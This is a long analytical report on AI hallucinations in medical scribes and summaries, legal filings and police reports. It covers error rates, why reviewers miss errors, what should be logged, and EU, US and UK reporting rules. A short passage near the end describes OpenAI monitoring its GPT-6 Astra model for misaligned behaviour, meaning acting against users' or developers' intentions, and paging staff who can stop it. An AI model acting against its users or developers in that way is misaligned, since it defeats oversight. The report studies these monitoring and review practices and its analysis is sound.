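Ontario's auditor general reported on AI scribes in May 2026. Before approving 20 suppliers, the province had tested their products on two simulated consultations. All 20 had some accuracy problem, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026) reports that nine fabricated information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed.

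Nine of the 20 suppliers produced at least one note with made-up content. Each supplier produced two notes, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained something made up. Two consultations per supplier are far too few to rank the suppliers. The health consultant Will Falk objects in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests took place several years ago and that newer systems are better. That is very likely true, but a hospital that bought a scribe because it was on the approved list would still want to know how the current version performs.

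An AI scribe can also copy someone else's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe copied 11 of them into its notes, and the other copied 12. Comparing the notes with the interpreter's words would not catch these errors.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The 2% reported for MedAgentBrief and the 12% reported for Epic's tool are not directly comparable. The 2% is a share of whole summaries, while the 12% is a share of short statements, of which Epic's summaries had about 60 each. Converting both to errors per summary would not be enough, because physicians found the errors in one study and software found them in the other.

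Definitions of hallucination also differ. CREOLA counts a note that contradicts the consultation as a hallucination, while Stanford calls that an inaccuracy. On CREOLA's definition, ChatEHR's rate would be 2.33 hallucinations per summary instead of 0.73. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Nairobi, found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%), but that count included clinical misjudgements. One response treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. A check against the record would have missed this error because the number itself was correct.

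| System | Reported result | Unit | Compared with | Who or what found the errors | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR | 2.33 unsupported claims | Per summary | Patient's record | Model judge, with no local validation reported | 1 to 5, scored by a model; results not published |
| Epic's summary tool | 11.79% | Short statements | Patient's notes | Software validated on 5 summaries | Not given |
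| CREOLA experiments | 1.47% | Sentences in the note | Transcript of a mock consultation | Two doctors and a senior clinician | Major or minor, then five levels of harm |
| MedAgentBrief | 2% | Summaries with feedback | Physician's knowledge of the patient | Treating physician | No harm to severe harm or death |
| UC Davis scribe | 11.5% | Rated notes | Physician's memory of the visit | Treating physician | 0 to 5 |
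| Ontario scribes | 9 of 20 | Suppliers | Two simulated consultations | Provincial evaluators | Not given |

A hospital choosing between two tools would learn more from a small test of its own than from this table. It could use both tools for the same 200 patients, have the same reviewers check the drafts without knowing which tool produced them, and count serious errors per draft, including omissions.

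## Do the people who review the output catch the errors?

Most organisations that use AI to draft documents rely on a professional to correct the draft before anyone acts on it. Shah and colleagues report that the training video for Stanford's ChatEHR stressed that clinicians must verify its output before using it for decisions. A researcher quoted by Mass General Brigham calls human review an essential safety step but not enough by itself. Experiments support that caution. Reviewers missed many errors, and in one simulation they missed most.

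### Planted errors in messages to patients

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers need drafts whose errors they already know. Biro and colleagues created such drafts for a simulation published in April 2025 and summarized in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors remained.

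Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates, which is equivalent to a sensitivity of about 25% to 35%. The best model judge in the German study of cancer letters reached 90%, although it had a different task and raised many false alarms.

The simulation was small. The doctors might have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer, or more careful because researchers were going to examine their edits.

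### Fewer edits, more inventions

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 hospital stays from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Each stay had one summary by a physician and one by a language model built into Epic's record system. Ten residents (doctors in training) read the patients' records for ten minutes and had three minutes to edit the summaries, without knowing which came from the model. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions.

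The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Their edits altered the meaning of the model's summaries about half as much as that of the physicians' summaries. Yet after the editing, the senior doctors found more confabulations (invented details) in the model's summaries than in the physicians', with an average difference of about one point on a ten-point scale.

Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is probably not the main explanation, because the residents did not know which text came from a machine. They may have edited the model's text less because it read well enough that they saw less to fix. Some of the difference in editing was also reasonable, since the senior doctors rated the model's summaries as more complete. Ratings like these do not measure how many inventions the residents removed or how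 many remained.

The result is a problem for any hospital that uses doctors' edits to measure quality. By that measure, the model's drafts were clearly better than the physicians'. If doctors edit less after an update, the drafts may have improved, their errors may have become more convincing, or doctors may have stopped reading closely.

### Why a trained reader misses an error

When people do know that advice comes from a machine, they can follow it even when it conflicts with their own expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

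| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The table may somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones could have raised the scores in the middle column.

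Reviewers were missing errors in software output before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Fluent text may make errors harder to catch, since a confident, well-written sentence gives the reader no reason to stop and check it. William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. An effect of fluency is plausible and fits the NYU result, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

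Lack of time is a better-established cause. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make automation bias more likely, and concludes that no known remedy reliably removes it. A thorough check also takes far longer than most reviewers have. At the pace of the VeriFact clinicians, checking a summary with 28 claims would take more than an hour, but the NYU residents had a total of 13 minutes to read and edit.

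Much of that hour would go on finding the right passage in the record. If checking takes longer than writing, a busy doctor has to choose between losing time and skipping the check. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a rural health system. They compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves (Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)).

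Errors are also rarer in daily work than in these experiments, which probably makes them harder to catch. In Biro's study, 22% of the drafts doctors reviewed contained an error, and in Dratsch's, radiologists faced one in 30% of the later images. At UC Davis, about 5% of scribe notes had a serious error. Doctors who rarely see a bad note have little reason to expect one, so the experiments may well overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

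Finally, reviewers may see no point in checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. An employer can change this more easily than it can change human psychology, for example by measuring what reviewers miss and telling them the result.

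### What user feedback leaves out

Reviewers who spot an error can report it, but few do. ChatEHR, which produced more than 23,600 answers in under three months, lets users give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down and describe what went wrong. Roughly 5% of users give feedback, which would be about 54 of the 1,075 regular users, and two-thirds of the feedback is positive.

If each of the 54 users who responded gave one verdict, 36 were satisfied and 18 were not. The share of all users who were dissatisfied could then be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who stayed silent was satisfied, to about 97%, if none of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the feedback alone cannot narrow the range.

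The people who respond are also unlikely to be typical. An annoyed doctor may be more likely to give feedback than a satisfied one, while a very busy doctor may close the window and look up the answer elsewhere. Feedback also misses the hallucinations that users don't notice, which are the ones most likely to reach a patient. If a summary invents a plausible operation and the doctor believes it, the doctor may even give the summary a thumbs up.

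Shah and colleagues report that 67.3% of the feedback on summarization requests was positive, even though their software flagged an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. A doctor may find a summary useful despite its errors, may not notice them, or may reasonably disagree that the flagged claims are unsupported.

Feedback is more useful for deciding which answers to review first. It was positive 72.6% of the time for summaries of a patient's history and 95.6% of the time for requests to identify what was delaying a patient's discharge. A team with time to review only one kind of answer could reasonably start with the history summaries.

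### Invented cases in court

In court, unlike in hospitals, an opponent has a strong motive to look up every citation. A recent English case shows how much this can matter. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had decided to continue prosecuting a child. Its written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 ruling called *R v J*. The High Court noted in its judgment of 29 October 2026 that no such ruling exists (Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

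Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes an error that a superior missed. A senior prosecutor compiled the record containing the citation on 21 April, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The error went unnoticed for more than five months, until the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October and the child's lawyers discovered that the ruling did not exist. By 15 October, about a week after the disclosure, the prosecutor was explaining the citation in a witness statement.

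The prosecutor said the citation was a mistake for *R v JTB*, a real ruling from 2009. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided the error did not affect the outcome. The child's lawyer accepted several of the legal principles attributed to *R v J* as uncontroversial, and the judges rejected criticisms of the others. In this report's terms, the claims were unsupported by the cited source but not false.

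The court did not establish how the citation got into the record. Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understood it came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, even perfect monitoring of the CPS's own AI systems might have missed it. The CPS had already admitted in July to putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, although those errors were discovered before the hearing.

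Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who had no professional to check the draft. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers, which are a better test of professional review. In June 2026, lawyers accounted for about 40% of the US cases (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). They make up only 18% of the 100 British entries in barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*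 (2026), and another 18% are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the tracker includes suspected and disputed cases and that its percentages do not show which group makes more errors.

Country totals don't make a reliable ranking either. The United States had 1,116 of the 1,600 cases in Charlotin's database in June, followed by Canada with 173 and Australia with 74 (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Charlotin told Robert that the database covers the United States especially well because court information is more accessible there.

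The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. He may well be right, but nobody knows how many filings contained invented material that no court noticed, or how many errors lawyers caught before filing. The database therefore cannot be used to calculate how often professional review fails.

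The errors may also be getting harder to catch. Hicks cites research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on rulings that courts had set aside. A free lookup tool can expose an invented case within seconds, but catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, and a judge has little reason to mention it.

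A lawyer who has been caught citing invented cases may still fail to check the next citation. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again. A justice quoted by Scientific American said more invented cases appeared "at the end of the very next sentence."

### What could help reviewers

There is much less evidence for remedies than for the problem. One remedy is to make the source easier to find. After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI-generated summary to the original clinical note, but Becker's Hospital Review reports no test of whether reviewers then caught more errors. Duke's trial of Scout did not test this either. Links help only if reviewers open them, so a hospital should at least record how often they do.

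Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong. The danger is that readers then stop checking everything else. Whether this matters depends on how good the detector is, and the share of errors caught is

caught = Se × f + (1 − Se) × u

where Se is the detector's sensitivity, f is the share of correctly marked errors that the reader goes on to fix, and u is the share of unmarked errors that the reader still finds. Suppose a reader without any marks catches 35% of errors. With a detector that has 90% sensitivity, the reader might fix 80% of the marked errors but become careless and find only 10% of the rest. The total is still 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%, a large improvement. With a detector that catches only 30% of errors, the same reader would find 31%, slightly fewer than with no marks at all.

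These figures are invented, so a hospital would have to measure its own. It could do so by routinely repeating Biro's experiment with seeded errors. Software would add a known error to an occasional draft, record whether the reviewer removes it, and block the document until the error is gone. The block is essential because a seeded error could do harm if it reached a patient's record.

Seeding also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers remove 35% of the seeded errors and correct 14 real ones in a month, there were probably about 40 real errors (14 ÷ 0.35), of which about 26 got through. This assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The estimate also requires a fair number of seeded errors, since catching 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 59%. Staff should know that the programme exists, partly out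 of fairness and partly because knowing that any draft might contain a planted error could make them more careful.

Adding a second reader seems like the simplest way to catch more errors. If two readers each catch 35% of errors independently, together they catch 58% (1 − 0.65²). They would probably catch fewer in practice, because an error plausible enough to fool one reader is likely to fool the other, and each may assume that the other has checked. In one case from Charlotin's database, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his attorney three cases that Google's Bard had invented. The attorney filed them after a misunderstanding about who was supposed to verify them, and another of Cohen's lawyers later discovered the problem. A second reader is likely to be more useful if given a specific job, such as opening every cited case, than if asked only to look over the draft.

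### Doctors make errors too

Human drafts also contain errors, so a fair test compares AI drafts with human drafts rather than with a perfect document. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two at the University of California, San Francisco. For 100 hospital stays, 22 senior physicians reviewed one summary by a doctor and one by a model without knowing which was which. They counted inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, and scored the possible harm from 0 to 7.

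| | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm score of an error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Average harm score of a whole summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse | 6 | 5 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, but its errors were about as harmful on average as theirs. Reviewers rated the model's and the physicians' summaries about equally for overall quality. The physicians made errors too, so having a doctor write a summary is a weak guarantee of its accuracy.

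Nobody had corrected the model's summaries, whereas in a hospital a doctor would review them first. To bring them down to the physicians' 1.82 errors per summary, the reviewer would have to remove about 37% of the model's errors without adding any. Biro's doctors fixed roughly 25% to 35%, which would leave 1.9 to 2.2 errors per summary. This estimate is rough because it combines different tasks and kinds of error. The UCSF team did its analysis in July 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer errors before review.

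The NYU study is closer to real use because it compared the summaries after editing. Overall scores were similar, but the model's summaries were more complete and contained more invented details. At UCSF, the model's summaries were less comprehensive than the physicians', so using a model does not reliably make summaries more complete. NYU Langone next planned a randomized trial to compare clinicians with and without the tool on the quality of their notes and the time they spent on them.

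## What should be logged, and what must be reported?

When a hallucination harms someone, an investigator can trace where it came from only if the organisation practises outcome logging, which means recording what a system produced, what people did with it and what followed. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Few laws yet require enough logging to make this possible.

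### Following one invented allergy

In a hypothetical case, a woman goes into hospital with a broken hip. Her record notes that her sister is allergic to penicillin, but the summary a model drafts from it reads "Allergies: penicillin". A doctor corrects a date elsewhere in the draft and signs it, and a nurse copies the allergy into the patient's chart.

In June, the woman returns with a bloodstream infection that a drug from the penicillin family would treat best. Because of the chart, her doctors choose the antibiotic vancomycin instead, which damages her kidneys. Her daughter then tells them that her mother has taken penicillin many times without trouble.

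The investigator starts with the allergy in the chart and works backwards. A complete log would have these fields:

| Field | Content in this case | What the investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Patient number, time, the doctor's request, version of the record | Whether the system had the right patient's current record |
| Retrieved passages | The note about the sister | Whether the search fetched a stranger's note or the model misread the right one |
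| Model and prompt version | Exact model, settings and standing instructions | Which other summaries might have the same fault |
| Output | The unedited draft | Whether the model or the doctor wrote the allergy line |
| Detector scores | The checker's verdict on the line, and any warning shown | Whether the checker missed the error or the doctor ignored a flag |
| Human edits | One corrected date, with the doctor's name and the time | Whether anyone changed the allergy line |
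| Final text | The signed summary, linked to the entry in the chart | Whether the chart entry came from an AI draft at all |
| Later outcome | The June infection, the kidney damage, the daughter's correction | Whether the error did any harm |

The link between the summary and the chart is the one most likely to be missing, because the nurse copies the allergy outside the AI tool. Without that link, the investigator finds an entry under the nurse's name and has no reason to open the AI system's log, however complete it is. One solution is to give every draft an ID number and store that number with anything that staff copy from the draft.

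A shared ID also helps with the problem Rao and colleagues call fragmented logging. The hospital's record system, the search software, the model's supplier and the checker may each keep a separate log. If an investigator cannot match their entries, each log gives only part of the history of a draft.

The hospital has to store the draft itself, because the model's output varies between runs and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. If that version is still available, engineers can repeat the request 50 times and count how often the false allergy appears. If it appears in 10 of the 50 runs, the hospital should search for other summaries in which the same model mistook a relative's allergy for the patient's.

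### Why outcomes are hard to link to a draft

In the example, the harm occurs three months after the draft, and nobody marks the draft as wrong before then. A hospital that deleted its logs after 60 days would have no logs left to investigate. Rao and colleagues list late, costly and missing labels among the barriers to monitoring, along with the extra work of tracking results over long periods.

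Doctors who correct errors silently also make outcomes harder to record. Suppose a doctor notices another invented allergy and deletes it before signing. If the log keeps only the final text, the draft appears to have been accurate. If the log keeps both the draft and the final text, it shows the deletion but not the reason, since doctors also delete true statements to save space. A one-click reason such as "not in the record" would help, though it would take a little of the doctor's time.

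Even a complete log may not establish what caused the harm. Suppose kidney damage occurs in 10% of patients who take vancomycin and in 5% of similar patients who take a penicillin (these figures are invented). Among 200 patients who received vancomycin because of a false allergy, about 20 would have kidney damage, but about 10 of them would have had it even with a penicillin. The hospital could estimate that the false allergies caused about ten injuries, but it couldn't identify the patients whose injuries they caused.

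Hospitals can collect some of the missing labels from later corrections to the chart. When a test or a relative disproves a listed allergy, software can check whether the entry came from an AI draft. This check finds only errors that someone eventually corrects, so it is also worth rechecking a random sample of summaries after, say, 90 days.

Guan and colleagues describe a way to monitor a model without labels, by comparing its recent outputs as a group with its earlier ones. If the share of summaries listing a penicillin allergy rises from 10% to 14% in the week after an update, and the patients are similar, the update is a likely cause. The comparison cannot identify which allergies are false, but it may give a warning before anyone is hurt.

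### Police reports and the missing first draft

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated it in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. At that time, the draft disappeared when the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company did not store drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

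Without the draft, nobody could establish whether the officer or the model had written a disputed sentence. If a report stated that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer might have seen it or the model might have guessed it from the audio. EFF also points out that an officer who lied in a report could blame the AI.

Some police forces could not list the reports written with Draft One. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one".

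California then passed SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies any footage used and the person who used the AI. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct.

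Utah's SB 180 requires a disclosure and an accuracy check, according to EFF. Both are useful, but the disclosure shows a court only that AI was involved. The first draft kept under California's law lets a defence lawyer compare what the model wrote with what the officer signed.

Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. It is off unless an agency turns it on. Another setting deletes drafts when the related footage reaches the end of its storage period. A California agency that keeps reports longer than footage would break the law by using this setting, and Axon advises such agencies to leave it off.

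Even with the draft saved, one field from the allergy table is incomplete. Before generating a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details for the model to include. Axon records that the officer did so but does not store the words. Suppose the draft says the suspect held a knife, but nobody on the recording mentions one. The officer may have added that detail or the model may have invented it, and a reviewer could not tell which from the log. An agency could fully comply with section 13663 and still have this gap, because the section requires it to identify the footage but not to keep what the officer added.

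Axon does not save the intermediate edits, but an investigator can see their overall effect by comparing the first draft with the final report. That comparison is more informative than the share of words changed. Agencies can require officers to change a minimum share of each draft, set between 10% and 40%, but Axon counts moved words as changes, so an officer could meet the minimum without correcting anything.

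Agencies can also have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. This tests whether the officer has read the page, but not whether they would notice a wrong name, which the plausible seeded errors described earlier are meant to test.

### What a log costs in privacy

A log detailed enough to solve the allergy case contains a patient's medical history and shows how carefully her doctor reads. Removing the names does not fully protect their privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details in an incident report could help an outsider identify the people involved. They also cite work on the legal obstacles to sharing logs, which may contain personal data or be covered by a supplier's promises to its customers.

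The privacy objection seems stronger against sharing logs than against keeping them. A hospital already stores the patient's record, so its log can refer to a note by ID and version number instead of copying it, provided the record system preserves old versions. The draft is new text, so the hospital has to keep it in full. Staff who monitor error rates can work from counts, so only investigators need to open individual entries. Some monitoring tools already publish only aggregated results.

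How long to keep a log depends on how long an error can do harm. A false allergy can stay in a chart for decades, so California's rule of keeping the draft as long as the final document makes more sense for hospitals than a fixed period of months. A draft is only a page or two of text, so it takes little storage.

Organisations may also log too little for reasons other than privacy. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that some have reasons to hide unfavourable information. Axon's remark about "disclosure headaches" is consistent with this. Logging also fails when staff use AI tools on their own phones or accounts, a problem one participant raised. Improving the official system's log will not fix that.

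### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes logging and reporting duties for "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and systems that help judges research the law. But a lawyer's research assistant is generally not high-risk under the Act, and a scribe that only transcribes speech may not count as a medical device.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed several of its duties. As of December 2026, the main ones are:

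| Article | Who must act | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the supplier) | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| 26 | Deployer (such as a hospital) | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and pass on news of serious incidents | The same dates |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use | 2 August 2026 |
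| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died | 2 August 2026 |

No supplier seems to have to report a hallucination under Article 73 yet, even though the amendments left the start dates of Articles 72 and 73 unchanged. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties not specifically addressed keep their original dates. But Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the postponed dates, which includes every system in use today, unless their design changes significantly after those dates.

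It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model, as suppliers often do, would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many European hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The European Commission has not yet published guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires, and has until 2 September 2027 to do so. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and support monitoring, but for most systems it does not specify the fields. A supplier might argue that times, user names and error codes are enough, although they would not solve the allergy case.

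Most reports will go to national authorities. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the company will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead. This exception does not cover medical devices.

### Which hallucinations are serious incidents?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as a system failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for medical summaries because they nearly always affect patients through a doctor's actions.

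The supplier must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It does not need to be certain, which matters because outcomes are hard to attribute. The judgements below assume that the system is high-risk and that the duty applies.

| Event | Serious incident? |
|---|---|
| An invented allergy leads to a drug choice that causes kidney failure | Yes, if the link is reasonably likely |
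| A doctor deletes the invented allergy before signing | No |
| The invented allergy stays in the chart but never affects treatment | No |
| A summary leaves out a real allergy and the patient has a life-threatening reaction | Yes, although nothing was hallucinated |
| A summary invents the detail that a patient came by taxi | No, however often it happens |
| A court's research tool invents a ruling, and a judge jails someone because of it | Probably, as a breach of the right to a fair trial |

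The definition therefore covers some omissions but excludes most hallucinations. This is reasonable for a regulator, which could not process a report on every unsupported claim. However, a supplier's serious incident reports then cannot show how often its system hallucinates.

EU medical device law already applies, and it covers more near misses than the AI Act. If a summary tool is a medical device, its maker must report failures that seriously harmed someone's health or might have. An invented allergy that reached a patient's chart could qualify even if nobody was hurt. To avoid double reporting, the AI Act requires separate reports on medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

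### The United States and Britain

US reporting duties also depend on whether the software is a medical device. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurred. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

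A 2016 law removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. They include many record systems, as well as decision aids that let a clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. Suppliers generally treat scribes and summary tools as outside the definition too. A hospital can report errors in such products to the FDA, but neither it nor the supplier has to. Reporting the same false allergy could therefore be mandatory if it came from a regulated device but optional if it came from a scribe.

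Regulated devices are not always well monitored. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that most radiology systems in use lack robust performance monitoring, even though regulators now favour oversight throughout a product's life.

Fang and colleagues propose requiring suppliers to make monitoring possible before they deploy a product. Their method has five independent models examine the same brain scan and reports how many agree with the main model. A hospital could log that number without access to the commercial product's internals. The method detects bleeding on scans and does not check text, but the proposed requirement would be just as useful for summary tools, because hospitals often cannot see which passages or model version a commercial product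 used.

In April 2025, NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes. It advised that a product that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, is likely to be a medical device. It also expected suppliers and hospitals to follow NHS clinical safety standards, which require a log of known hazards and a named clinician responsible for safety. A hazard log lists what could go wrong, such as "the scribe may invent an allergy", so it does not replace a record of individual drafts. Staff can report harm or near misses through the NHS's national system for patient safety events.

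### Voluntary reports and incident databases

Voluntary reporting can cover products and near misses that the law leaves out. In August 2026 ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would notice. If five hospitals each report one case of a relative's allergy appearing in a patient's summary, and all five use the same product, the fault is probably in the product.

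To make such matches possible, a report should include the product and model version, the false statement, the source passage and whether the error reached a patient. All of these come from the log described above. ECRI also runs a patient safety organisation, and US law keeps reports to such organisations confidential. Confidentiality makes hospitals more willing to report, but it also means patients and researchers may learn little from the reports.

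Public databases of AI incidents include those of the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rao and colleagues cite research that found each database uses its own criteria, so their totals are not comparable. The term "AI incident" also has no settled definition. One workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which seems plausible but is not a NIST finding.

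Relying on news reports would distort any comparison between professions. An invented ruling becomes public when a judge writes about it, which makes Charlotin's database of court filings possible, but an invented allergy usually stays in a confidential chart. A reader who counted published incidents might conclude that lawyers have a far worse problem with hallucinations than doctors, when the difference could be mostly in what becomes public.

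Incident databases also capture harm poorly when it is spread thinly over many people, a difficulty Rao and colleagues found in earlier research. Suppose a summary tool adds a false penicillin allergy to one chart in 500. Among a million patients, 2,000 would have a false allergy on record, and many would at some point receive a less suitable antibiotic. Few of these cases would make the news or meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Hospitals could find the total only by tracing the allergies in their charts back to the drafts they came from.

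## Is ungrounded content a safety failure or a quality defect?

Whether a hospital treats an invented allergy as a safety failure or a quality defect affects who hears about it, how quickly, and what they can do. Suppose a summary tool starts adding false penicillin allergies to patients' charts on a Friday evening. The two labels might lead to these responses:

| | Quality defect | Safety failure |
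|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert | The product manager, in the monthly report | The engineer on call and the patient safety officer, that evening |
| Who may stop the tool | A committee, after weighing the cost | Whoever is on call |
| What staff report | A fault, to the supplier | An incident, followed by a check of every affected chart |
| What blocks the next version | An average error rate above the target | Any failure in the tests for false allergies |

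The label does not change the hospital's legal duties, but those cover few hallucinations, so the hospital's own rules usually decide what happens.

AI companies face the same choice. OpenAI treats misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its users or developers, as a safety matter. When its staff use GPT-6 Astra with tools, software looks for misaligned behaviour and pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before making them widely available to its staff. Astra's system card describes no such monitoring or required tests for hallucinations. It reports only that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor.

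### The case for calling it a quality defect

Language models produce some false statements in normal use, much as a factory produces some faulty parts. A hospital can use the sampling and control charts described earlier to count the errors, set a limit and work to get below it. These errors don't involve an attacker or a model exceeding its permissions, so many of the methods safety teams use against misuse would not help.

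There are also too many errors to treat each one as an emergency. Stanford estimated that ChatEHR summaries contained more than 16,000 unsupported claims over 84 days, or about 190 a day. If a safety officer spent 20 minutes on each, the hospital would need about eight officers on duty every day, and they would probably spend much of their time on harmless mistakes. Staff who get 190 alarms a day may soon ignore them all, including those for serious errors, such as one about a patient's allergy.

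Calling every error a safety problem can also make the word "safety" less useful. Models tend to become more accurate as they become more capable, so a company could present ordinary product improvements as safety work, which critics call "safetywashing". *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that, in tests on medical tasks, the median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for four specialised medical ones. The paper concludes that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning ability, not from narrow training. If so, a company that builds a more capable model for purely commercial reasons can say it has made medicine safer.

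Reducing hallucinations helps companies sell AI systems, which is a good reason to distrust the "safety" label in marketing. It does not show that hallucinations are harmless, because a feature can help sell a product and still make it safer, as better brakes do for cars.

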